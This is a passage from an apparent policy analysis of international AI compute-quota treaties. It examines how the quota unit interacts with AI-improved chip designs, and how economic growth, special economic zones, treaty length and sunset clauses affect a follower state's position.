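Suppose the leader has a quota of 120 and the follower 100, and both start with the same chips. The leader then designs a new chip that the follower can't get. It draws as much power as the old chip but is twice as fast, so it does twice as many operations per watt. The table illustrates this hypothetical case, using one old chip as the unit of compute.

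| Quota counted in | What the leader may run | Leader's compute | Ratio to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 120 new chips | 240 | 2.4 |
| Megawatts | 120 new chips | 240 | 2.4 |
| Operations per second | 60 new chips | 120 | 1.2 |
| Operations per training run | Any number of chips | 240 if it runs 120 new chips | 2.4, but with no larger runs |

If a quota is counted in chips or megawatts, the whole gain from better chip design goes back into research as more experiments and AI researchers. At λ = 0.5, this raises the leader's research speed from 1.10 to 1.55 times the follower's, so its lead grows by 6.6 months a year instead of 1.1.

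If the quota is counted in operations per second, the leader can run only 60 of the new chips. It does the same research as before on half the electricity, so the better design only lowers its costs.

If the treaty limits only the operations per training run, the leader can't train a larger model. But it can do twice as many runs in the same time, each using half the electricity, and operate twice as many copies of the finished model. To hold the ratio at 1.2, the treaty would have to count all the operations a state performs in a period such as a year.

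Quotas counted in chips and quotas counted in megawatts give different results if the designers use the gain in another way. A chip that does the same work as the old one on half the power adds no compute under a chip quota but doubles it under a power quota. A chip that is twice as large, runs twice as fast and uses twice the power doubles compute under a chip quota but adds none under a power quota.

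The choice of unit already matters on the day the treaty is signed. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and a follower that can't buy from it may have slower ones. If the follower's chips were half as fast, quotas of 120 chips for the leader and 100 for the follower would give the leader 2.4 times as much compute.

### What a count of operations misses

A chip's rated speed is a peak that real workloads seldom reach, so a design can improve useful output without raising the rating. A recent example is Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run finished models. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) compares it with Nvidia's new Rubin chip. The latest Jalapeño peaks at 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 17.5 quadrillion for a Rubin die of similar size. A treaty that counted peak operations would therefore allow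 about 131 Jalapeños for every 100 Rubin dies.

Yet an earlier version of Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt than Rubin had in the results Nvidia published in July, partly because Jalapeño moves less data and so keeps its arithmetic units busier. The comparison is provisional, because OpenAI supplied the numbers, the tests used fairly simple tasks, and the software for both chips is immature. But it shows how a leader could gain useful compute even under a quota counted in operations per second.

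AI chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a rating in operations per second also depends on the length of the numbers. Total processing performance, or TPP, corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by the length of each number in bits. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 2,000 trillion 4-bit ones, gets the same score either way. If researchers who train models with 8-bit numbers learn to train equally good ones with 4-bit numbers, they can do twice as many useful operations under the same TPP quota.

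A treaty could count the operations that chips actually perform, so busier chips would use up the quota sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting that could help. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check it by re-running some of the work, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. The method is meant to rule out large training runs, but similar records could support a yearly total. Counting operations would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and re-running the work requires a data centre that both sides trust.

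### How much AI improves chips

Google's AlphaChip, which arranges the large blocks of circuitry on a chip, is the best-known case of AI-assisted chip design. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip produces layouts in hours that would take people weeks or months. Google uses these layouts in its own AI chips (TPUs). *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that three successive TPU generations contained 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts.

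Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip beats existing methods. Goldie and colleagues, who include AlphaChip's inventors, objected that the critics' early tests did not first train AlphaChip on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many worker processes to collect experience as the original work, and stopped training too soon. *Nature*, which had published the original work, investigated the critics' complaints and issued an addendum that Goldie and colleagues regard as vindication.

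The critics then ran new tests with Google's pre-trained model, more compute and newer chip technology. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports these tests, which compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a decades-old search method. Annealing got the best score on AlphaChip's own measure in six of nine cases. On one design it used 896 processor-hours, against 21,507 for AlphaChip. AlphaChip beat annealing on one measure of timing in six of the nine cases, but human experts did better than AlphaChip on most of the large designs. Google hadn't released all its data and code by November 2025, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the original result. AlphaChip may well work better inside Google, where it can be trained on a large collection of private designs. The numbers in this dispute measure the quality of layouts,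 not how much faster a finished chip runs.

Google's newer system, AlphaEvolve, writes programs, tests them and improves on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now uses the system regularly in TPU design and has built one of its circuits into the next generation of TPUs. The system also needed only two days to find better rules for managing a chip's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

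A large gain in one component can produce a much smaller gain across the whole system. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel, a small program that runs a single step on the chip, by 23 percent, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. Better scheduling recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide compute. These improvements need no new hardware, so they belong with the software loop, and a quota on chips, power or peak operations doesn't limit them.

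OpenAI says AI made Jalapeño's matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic, 10 percent smaller, and another group of arithmetic circuits 8 percent smaller. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives a much larger figure for the whole chip, 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as leading Nvidia systems. But Shan and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because Jalapeño has newer memory. Nobody has separated AI's contribution from the engineers'. The chip isn't designed for training, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out, so it would help a state under a cap run AI researchers but not train their successors.

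The area savings allow a rough estimate of AI's own effect. If a 10 percent smaller matrix engine let the leader fit 11 percent more compute onto every chip at the same power, the real ratio would rise from 1.2 to 1.33, and the lead after five years would grow from 5.7 to 9.3 months. This assumption likely overstates the gain, since the engine is only part of the chip.

The largest gain AI has produced without human help is on a university processor. In *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), AI agents redesigned BOOM, an open-source processor core that researchers had developed for more than a decade. In less than a month, the agents made it 2.34 times as fast with 33 percent more area, or about 1.76 times the speed per unit of area. Cui and colleagues had spent many months setting up the system. The new version exists only in simulation and on reprogrammable test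 hardware. BOOM is also a general-purpose core that started well behind commercial designs, so a company that already employs hundreds of chip designers has fewer easy gains left.

Agents can also take a chip design from a written description to a finished layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report that their agent designed a simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. The processor performs about as well as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described an AI inference accelerator that took about 80 hours to design. These results support the claim that AI will shorten chip design more than the claim that it will soon produce much better chips than the leading companies do.

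### From a finished design to a working fleet

Design is only the first stage. At tape-out, the designers send the finished layout to the manufacturer, which makes the first chips. Engineers then test them, and a serious fault can mean another round of manufacturing. Mass production and installation follow.

OpenAI (2026) says that its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and credits Broadcom's expertise as well as its own models. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting from the hiring of the first team members. Shilov's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (2026) puts the usual design time at 18 to 24 months, and suggests that Broadcom saved time by reusing existing circuits.

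Tape-out was in November 2025. OpenAI plans to install the first chips by the end of 2026, but most of the output will come in late 2027, about two years after tape-out. With a nine-month design stage, it therefore takes 33 months from the start of design to produce chips in large numbers, compared with 42 to 48 months at the usual design speed. Even if AI cut the design time to nothing, it would still take about two years.

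Replacing a national fleet takes longer still. According to Jon Peddie Research, OpenAI's near-term target is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño capacity. At 700 watts per chip, that is at most 143,000 chips, or 0.7 percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite as the world total.

The next table compares these delays with possible treaty terms. It assumes that on the day the treaty takes effect, the leader begins designing a chip that is twice as fast as its current ones and draws the same power. The leader installs the first of these chips after 22 months and from then on replaces a quarter of its fleet each year. The table also assumes that the follower's chips don't improve, nothing diffuses, and λ is 0.5.

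| Length of treaty | Real compute ratio at the end | Lead with quotas in chips or power | Lead with quotas in operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.25 | 2.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 3 years | 1.55 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| 5 years | 2.15 | 13.1 months | 5.7 months |
| 10 years | 2.4 | 46 months | 11.5 months |

A two-year treaty would end before the new chip made any noticeable difference, but a five-year treaty that counted quotas in the wrong unit would set the follower back an extra 7.4 months. The delay before a new chip has an effect protects the follower less if the leader is already developing chips when it signs. If the leader had just reached tape-out, its lead after two years would be 3.0 months instead of 2.3.

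AI might shorten the later stages too. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. During a treaty of ordinary length, a state is therefore much more likely to gain from better chip designs for existing factories than from a new kind of factory.

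### Keeping the unit up to date

A doubling is modest compared with ordinary chip progress. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation's GB200 system. If the leader filled a power quota of 120 with Rubin systems and the follower filled its quota of 100 with GB200 systems, the leader's real advantage would be about 6.5 to one, close to today's American advantage of seven to one. The follower would lose most of what it had gained by negotiating a ratio of 1.2, even if AI had no part in the design.

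The simplest protection is to define the quota by a fixed reference chip. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this by counting clusters in H100-equivalents, based on processing speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The draft also lets the parties change its limits after it takes effect.

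A treaty with quotas would need a rating for every new type of chip before anyone installed it in large numbers. The gap of a year or more between tape-out and mass installation gives inspectors time to test the chip. They could measure both its peak speed and its speed on a set of real AI tasks, and use whichever gives the higher rating. That would catch a chip like Jalapeño. Its owner would have a reason to hold back good software until the test was over, so inspectors could repeat the test at scheduled reviews.

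Some negotiators may prefer to count megawatts, because outsiders can measure power without learning what the chips are doing. They could cut the power quotas as chips improve, but cutting both sides' quotas by the same percentage doesn't remove the leader's advantage if only the leader has the better chips. In the example where the leader's chips do twice as much computing per megawatt, halving both quotas leaves the leader with 60 megawatts and the follower with 50. The leader's compute returns to 120, while the follower's falls to 50, so the ratio is still 2.4. The treaty would have to adjust each side's quota for the chips it runs, which amounts to counting operations.

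More efficient chips also make cheating easier to hide, whatever unit the quotas are counted in. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest site satellites can reliably find uses about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. With chips that do twice as much computation per watt, a secret site with the same computing capacity would need only about 5 megawatts.

A treaty could also adjust for better algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that these cut the compute needed for a given capability between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower its limit on computation to compensate. If the agency lowered both quotas by the same percentage, the ratio would stay at 1.2, because the treaty would already count operations.

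## Economic growth from permitted AI

A quota can cover every operation a state's chips perform without limiting what the state earns from them. A state with 20 percent more compute can put 20 percent more AI systems to work in its economy. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI will cause a divergence like that of the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries grew much richer than the rest. A small compute advantage could do this only if it made the leader's economy grow faster year after year. A modest one-time increase in the size of the leader's economy would be much less of a threat to the follower.

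### A larger economy or a faster-growing one

Suppose the elasticity of output with respect to AI labour is 0.3, meaning that 1 percent more AI labour raises output by about 0.3 percent. If two economies are identical except that the leader has 20 percent more AI labour, the leader's output is 1.2^0.3 = 1.056 times the follower's, or 5.6 percent higher. If nothing else changes, this gap is the same in the tenth year as in the first.

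A difference in growth rates compounds, but slowly at ordinary rates. If the leader grows by 3 percent a year and the follower by 2.5, the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's rises by a factor of (1.03/1.025)^10 = 1.05 in ten years, about the same as the one-off gain. At the rates in Scott Alexander's example, 150 percent and 100 percent, it rises by a factor of (2.5/2)^10, or about 9, in ten years. At 3 and 2.5 percent, the same increase would take about 460 years.

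The one-off gain can still increase if the leader's software becomes more efficient than the follower's, because AI labour is compute multiplied by software efficiency. With returns to research of 1.2, the leader's software is 2.5 times as efficient as the follower's by the time the follower's has improved a thousandfold. The leader then has 3 times the follower's AI labour and 39 percent more output. If a shortage of experiments limits the pace of research, the leader's software is only 1.23 times as efficient and its output about 12 percent higher.

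A state under a full cap also has to choose between using its extra compute for research and using it for the economy. Gan divides a state's compute between customers, capability research and safety research, and a chip used to serve customers can't be used for research at the same time. If both states put half their quotas into research, the leader has 60 units left for the economy and the follower has 50. The leader could instead match the follower's 50 units of research and put the other 70 into the economy. Its output would then be about 11 percent higher than the follower's, but it would no longer be gaining a research lead.

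### What the extra income can buy

A state can make a one-off gain last by spending the extra income on more of whatever produced it. If output rises by 1 percent and the state keeps investing the same share of its income, its stock of machines and buildings eventually rises by 1 percent too. If output has an elasticity of 0.3 with respect to this capital, it then rises by another 0.3 percent, which pays for more capital, and so on. The total gain is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, times the original.

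The more inputs a state can buy, the longer this continues. The illustration in the next table starts from the same 5.6 percent advantage. Under a full cap, that advantage comes from 20 percent more compute. Where states can buy compute freely, it has to come from something else, such as software that is 20 percent more efficient.

| What income can buy | Combined elasticity of those inputs | Eventual advantage in output |
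|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capital, with compute capped | 0.3 | 8% |
| Ordinary capital and compute | 0.6 | 15% |
| Capital and robots that replace all human labour, with compute capped | 0.7 | 20% |
| Capital, robots and compute, which together do everything | 1 | no limit |

In the last row, each round of investment is as large as the one before, so the loop never weakens and a more productive economy grows faster permanently. If the follower's economy doubles ten times in ten years, the leader's doubles 10.56 times and ends up nearly 1.5 times as large. To reach Alexander's growth rates this way, the leader's software would have to be about 2.5 times as efficient as the follower's from the start.

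A binding cap on all AI compute rules out the second and fourth rows, but a cap on training runs alone rules out neither, because the leader can still spend its profits on chips that serve customers, and those chips earn more profits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of investment in compute hardware at about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and the growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold. Investment therefore accounted for roughly 70 percent of the combined growth, measured in doublings. American investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026).

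Economists who model full automation get a similar result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that once machines can do every task, long-run growth is proportional to the growth of compute and robots. Until then, growth depends on making the people who still do necessary work more productive. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that if total compute stays bounded, human labour keeps a share of income indefinitely, because automating physical tasks takes so much computation. The direction of this result is plausible, but the paper uses implausible numbers. It puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at 10^22 operations a year, which is about a third of what a single H100 could do.

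Robots and factories can keep accumulating under a compute cap, but robots need chips to control them. If the treaty counts those chips, every robot uses quota that could have gone toward running AI researchers. If it exempts them, states have a reason to put more of their compute in robots. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers a related problem, whether an economic boom could produce so many consumer devices that a government could secretly assemble a large AI project from them. If production of such hardware looks likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would require producers to buy permits, redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or both.

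### Forecasts and the growth of 2026

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than fifty. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates including 1.5 extra percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. In RAND's simulations for 2025 to 2045, an economy that embraces AI agents grows 3.8 points faster. People who work in AI expect much more. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on economies that double.

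Much of this disagreement is about whether AI will do all human work or only some of it. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI that could do every human task would bring explosive growth, but analyses only specialised AI.

The forecasts matter because the same percentage advantage in growth rate creates a larger gap between economies when growth is faster. The next table assumes that 20 percent more compute makes the leader's growth rate 1.2 times the follower's for ten years, which is deliberately pessimistic for the follower. Both economies start at the same size.

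| Follower's growth per year | Leader's growth per year | Leader's economy relative to the follower's after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 12% | 1.20 |
| 30% | 36% | 1.57 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.91 |
| 100% | 120% | 2.59 |

Actual growth is still near the top of this table. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent (Econbrowser 2026, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*).

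Part of the difference comes from building AI rather than using it. A new data centre adds to output while workers build it, even if the models inside never make anyone more productive. Productivity is a better test of the gains from using AI, and the third-quarter figures are unremarkable. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives annual rates of 3.6 percent for nonfarm businesses and only 0.3 percent for manufacturing. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and over the whole year productivity rose by 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

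These figures also show that an elasticity of 0.3 is too high for today's economy, though it may fit a future one. The stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so potential AI labour has been growing about tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would have doubled every year. Even if AI had caused all of the 4.3 percent, the elasticity would be about 0.02, and 20 percent more AI labour would raise output by 0.3 percent. The elasticity could rise quickly once AI can take over whole jobs, and companies may not yet be using much of what current models can do. But a government that signed a short treaty today would have little reason to fear the economic channel during the treaty's first year or two.

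### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In a paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson makes the best-known argument that economic growth from permitted AI could compound a small advantage. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more labour, and that labour produces more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger, so whichever country starts ahead pulls further ahead.

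Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the pace of growth. If the leader starts 20 percent larger, it is 1.5 times the follower's size when the follower has doubled, and 3 times the follower's size when the follower has quadrupled. The leader's output in the equation becomes infinite when the follower reaches six times its original size. If the leader starts only 5.6 percent larger, it is 1.12 times the follower's size when the follower has doubled, but 2.1 times when the follower has grown tenfold.

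The equation assumes that a country can use its output to buy every kind of labour, including more AI. Under a binding cap on all compute, it can't buy more AI, so its AI labour can grow only through better software. The equation also treats each country as self-contained. But countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half, since an increase like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would bring it to about 70 percent.

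Even in the fastest row of the table above, a 20 percent compute edge would not take an economy from a quarter of world output to half within ten years. The economy would have to triple in size relative to all the others combined, and that row gives a factor of 2.6. The choice of allies could matter more than the quota, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. A follower might also worry less about its rival's share of world output than about its rival's size relative to its own, because the rival can become overwhelmingly larger than the follower without outgrowing everyone else.

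Davidson considers several other objections. No country makes everything it needs, so one that stopped trading might lose two thirds of its output at first, but if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. Members of a winning bloc might fear that a smaller group would later do the same to them, though a shared ideology or a single government could prevent that. He finds the diffusion of technology the most convincing objection, and thinks a leader would need a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A commenter on the Forethought paper replies that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if AI does research much faster, a head start of years, and perhaps of months, could be enough.

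Slow adoption weakens the leader's edge as long as its own companies can't use all their compute. It also means countries' growth may diverge for reasons a quota doesn't affect. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) describes research on why the United States gets more growth from AI than Europe does, and one difference is that American companies have invested far more in information technology. A follower with a smaller quota could keep up by adopting AI sooner.

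The same delay in adoption leaves a follower further behind in output as growth accelerates. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, where a fixed gap in seconds becomes a growing gap in metres. Quotas frozen at 1.2 to 1 produce a lead of 5.7 months in five years. That lead makes the leader's economy 1.4 percent larger than the follower's if both grow by 3 percent a year, and 39 percent larger if both double every year.

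Physical bottlenecks are already visible. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that some American businesses can't find construction workers because data centres have hired them, and that investment in other structures has been falling since early 2025. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. Davidson himself expects physical capital to take about a year to double even after AI can do all human work. That is very fast by historical standards but much slower than software might improve.

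If machines and electricity limit growth, the state with more compute may not grow faster. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that China leads the United States in industrial and humanoid robots, power plants, batteries and machine tools. China could therefore end up with the larger industrial economy even with a somewhat smaller compute quota, and the United States could fear falling behind.

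Trade spreads the gains as well. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several American companies compete to sell that advice, the German firms may keep most of the profit, and the new factories are in Germany either way. The current building boom is also spreading gains abroad, since much of the spending went on imported goods, according to Econbrowser. But trade helps a follower only if the leader will sell to it, and rivals that need a treaty to limit their AI are unlikely to trade it freely.

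A temporary gap could also become permanent. A country far ahead in output might claim unowned resources, especially solar energy in space, and keep them even after others caught up in technology. A compute treaty wouldn't prevent such claims.

### Special economic zones

Plan A's designers expect very fast economic growth even with limits on AI. In their scenario, real output grows by about 50 percent in 2032, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026). The AI Futures Project's economic model projects that world output will grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year. The designers say they are uncertain about these numbers. A LessWrong review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, calls them high and gives a guess of 30 to 60 percent a year for the United States under somewhat weaker limits.

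At such rates modest differences between countries would matter, so the plan confines AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties can monitor. It also caps growth in robot and compute production at fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and compute equal to 5 billion H100s. Companies must buy a permit costing around $200,000 for each robot, and the fees help pay a dividend to citizens.

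Both limits are generous by today's standards. Deloitte puts worldwide sales of industrial robots at about 500,000 a year since 2021, so the American allowance alone equals 160 years of sales at that rate. The permitted fourfold growth in compute is also faster than the recent 3.3-fold growth in the stock of AI chips. In the scenario, the limits still bind in 2032 because companies' demand for robots and compute is so high that permits become the main constraint on expansion.

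The zones mainly address secrecy. If all new factories are in places that foreign inspectors can visit, a government can't easily build a robot army or a bioweapons plant in secret. But inspections don't make two economies grow at the same rate. In Alexander's example, even if both governments watched every factory for ten years, the American economy would still end up nine times as large.

Numerical limits do more to prevent that. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the countries in the scenario use tradable compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. In Alexander's example, this would cut American growth from 150 to 100 percent and keep the two economies equal. The limit would not help a follower that can't grow that fast. If the leader doubled every year and the follower grew by 80 percent, the leader's economy would be 2.9 times as large after ten years. Permit trading would also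 have to stay within each country, because otherwise a richer leader could buy the follower's permits and exceed the quota ratio.

The starting allowances would be hard to agree on. The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal, because the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has, and a per-person limit would cut into China's lead. Negotiators would also have to define a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two. That seems reasonable if robots remain scarce, but the delay would give whichever side was building them faster less reason to accept a limit later.

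Letting compute grow inside the zones creates another danger. Davidson calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" because governments could switch them from serving customers to AI research if the deal collapsed. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth makes an intelligence explosion, a very rapid burst of AI-driven AI progress, about six times slower. By the same estimate, tenfold growth in compute under the treaty would make a later race about six times faster. Larsen, who led the work on the plan, suggests that someone write a version that limits compute itself. That version would also end the reinvestment loop, but it would give up much of the growth that is supposed to make the deal attractive.

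## Short terms and sunset clauses

With research elasticity at 0.5 and no diffusion, frozen quotas of 1.2 to 1 put the follower about one month further behind each year. A government might tolerate that for three years but not for thirty. A treaty can allow for this with a short term, after which it lapses unless both sides renew it. It can also include a sunset clause, which ends the whole agreement or one of its limits on a set date unless both sides renew it.

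### The commitment problem

When one state expects to grow weaker relative to another, the two can fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off. The political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The state that is gaining power can promise to be generous later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The declining state knows this, so it may prefer to fight while its position is still good.

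Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 100 in each of two years. If the declining state races now, it will get 60 a year, or 120 in total. If it signs a deal and lets its position weaken, the rising state will leave it only 10 in the second year. Even if it got all 100 in the first year, its total would be only 110, so it races. If it expected 30 in the second year, any first-year share above 90 would keep it in the deal. The rising state can therefore compensate the declining state for a mild decline, but not for a steep one.

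Under a compute cap, the follower is the declining state, and racing means buying as many chips as it can. If the leader's lead grows by only a month a year, the follower declines slowly, and the leader might compensate it with trade or access to better chips. A follower that expects automated research to multiply the gap in software efficiency also expects a steep decline, so it has more reason to refuse the cap. A short term helps because the follower has to rely on the leader's promises for only a few years at a time.

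A short term also gives each side less reason to hold out for a better deal. Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states have to settle on one of many possible deals before they can enforce it. If they expect to interact for a long time, enforcement gets easier, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But the deal also matters for longer, so each state has more reason to hold out.

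The clock result implies that over two years, a ratio of 1.2 produces a lead of 2.3 months and a ratio of 1.1 produces a lead of 1.2 months, so negotiators choosing between them are arguing over about one month. Over ten years, the difference is 5.6 months. A short term therefore lowers the stakes of the negotiation, but by less if both sides expect the first treaty's ratio to set the pattern for later treaties.

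### The longest term a follower could accept

Suppose the follower will tolerate a lead of up to M months. With frozen quotas, an equal start and no diffusion, the lead grows by q^λ − 1 months for each month that passes, so the longest tolerable term is

T = M / (q^λ − 1).

If M is 3, q is 1.2 and λ is 0.5, this is 3 ÷ 0.0954, or about 31 months. The table gives the result in months for other illustrative values.

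| Quota ratio (q) | Research elasticity (λ) | Tolerable lead of 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 20 | 61 | 123 |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 21 | 64 | 129 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 31 | 63 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 13 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 14 |

Uncertainty about λ alone changes the tolerable term by a factor of four. Cutting the leader's compute advantage from 20 to 10 percent almost doubles that term, so a follower can accept a larger disadvantage in exchange for an earlier end date.

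If the follower starts behind, the leader's initial lead uses up part of M. A follower that is six months behind and will accept being nine months behind has three months to spare, which again gives a term of 31 months. Diffusion lengthens the term. If the follower's copying removes 2 percent of the lead each month, the lead takes 49 months to reach three months, and if copying removes more than about 3.2 percent, the lead never reaches three months. Growing quotas also lengthen the term. If both quotas double every two years, the lead reaches three months after 43 months, and if they double every six months, it never does.

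A limit on the lead in months can be misleading if research speeds up. Suppose the follower chose three months because that was the most extra progress it could safely allow the leader at the pace of research on the day of signing. If automated research then runs three times as fast throughout the term, the same progress takes one month, so the tolerable lead falls to one month and the tolerable term to about 10 months.

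Negotiators won't know how fast research will go, so they might tie the treaty's end to progress instead of a calendar date. In this model, the leader has always made 9.5 percent more progress than the follower since the start, so the size of the lead depends on how much progress the follower has made. The treaty could come up for renewal once the follower's models had improved as much as they would have in 31 months at the old pace. The two governments would have to agree on a test that neither could manipulate, and a calendar date could be the backstop if the test failed.

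A follower that worries about the gap would choose a different term. If it will accept the leader's software being at most 1.25 times as efficient as its own, and r is 1, the gap reaches that limit when the follower's software has improved about tenfold. That takes 26 months if software improves threefold a year, and 12 months if it improves tenfold a year.

### What expiry leaves in place

When a treaty expires, the follower may leave, but the gap that has built up remains. If the two states renew the same quotas after each 31-month term, the follower is six months behind at the end of the second term and nine at the end of the third. A series of short treaties with the same quota ratio has the same effect as one long treaty.

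The result could be worse, because the leader bargains from a stronger position at each renewal. If it obtained a ratio of 1.2 in the first term, 1.3 in the second and 1.4 in the third, its lead after almost eight years would be 13 months instead of nine. If the follower foresees this, the commitment problem recurs in the renewals.

The right to leave is valuable only if the follower would do reasonably well outside the treaty. If the United States cut its compute advantage from sevenfold to 1.2-fold by putting chips in storage, it could switch them back on when the treaty ended. With λ at 0.5, the United States would do research 2.6 times as fast as China, and its lead would grow by 1.6 months every month. In less than two months, China would fall behind by as much as it had during the whole 31-month term. China's threat to leave would be much more credible if the treaty had required the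 United States to destroy the surplus chips or hand them to a third party.

### The costs of ending early and often

A known end date weakens enforcement because a state that cheats in the final months has little cooperation left to lose, whereas cheating mid-term risks years of it. Near the end, each state also has reason to prepare for the race that may follow.

A state could legally prepare for the end of a compute quota by designing new chips, building empty data centres and securing electricity for them. If the first chips are installed 22 months after design begins, as assumed earlier, a state that wanted new chips on the day a 31-month treaty ended would start designing them in the ninth month. Barnett warns that states expecting restrictions on AI may stockpile chips beforehand, and a state that expects restrictions to end has a similar incentive to prepare.

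Suppose the leader has prepared well enough to double its compute on the day of expiry, while the follower needs six months to do the same. The real ratio is 2.4 during those months, and the leader gains another 3.3 months, more than it gained during the term. A treaty can reduce this danger by requiring the states to decide on renewal well before it expires. For example, they could meet every year to extend an agreement that always had at least 18 months left. If either refused, both would have 18 months to prepare under inspection.

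Frequent renewals create more chances for failure. If each negotiation has a 10 percent chance of breaking down, a series of 31-month treaties has a 73 percent chance of getting through the three renewals needed to cover ten years. Two five-year treaties need only one renewal, which has a 90 percent chance of success. The risk is unlikely to stay at 10 percent, since governments change and the follower has more to complain about at each renewal.

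A short term may also end before inspectors can do their work properly. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. If a 31-month treaty started on the day of signing, that would use up 39 to 77 percent of its term. Friedman is more pessimistic in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, writing that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring is behind schedule or hasn't started. Yet the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

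Simpler inspections could begin sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside employees in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware by hand. A large forbidden training run would probably be hard to hide from such inspectors. A quota on a state's total compute use is harder to check, because inspectors must account for everything the chips do, not just find one large run.

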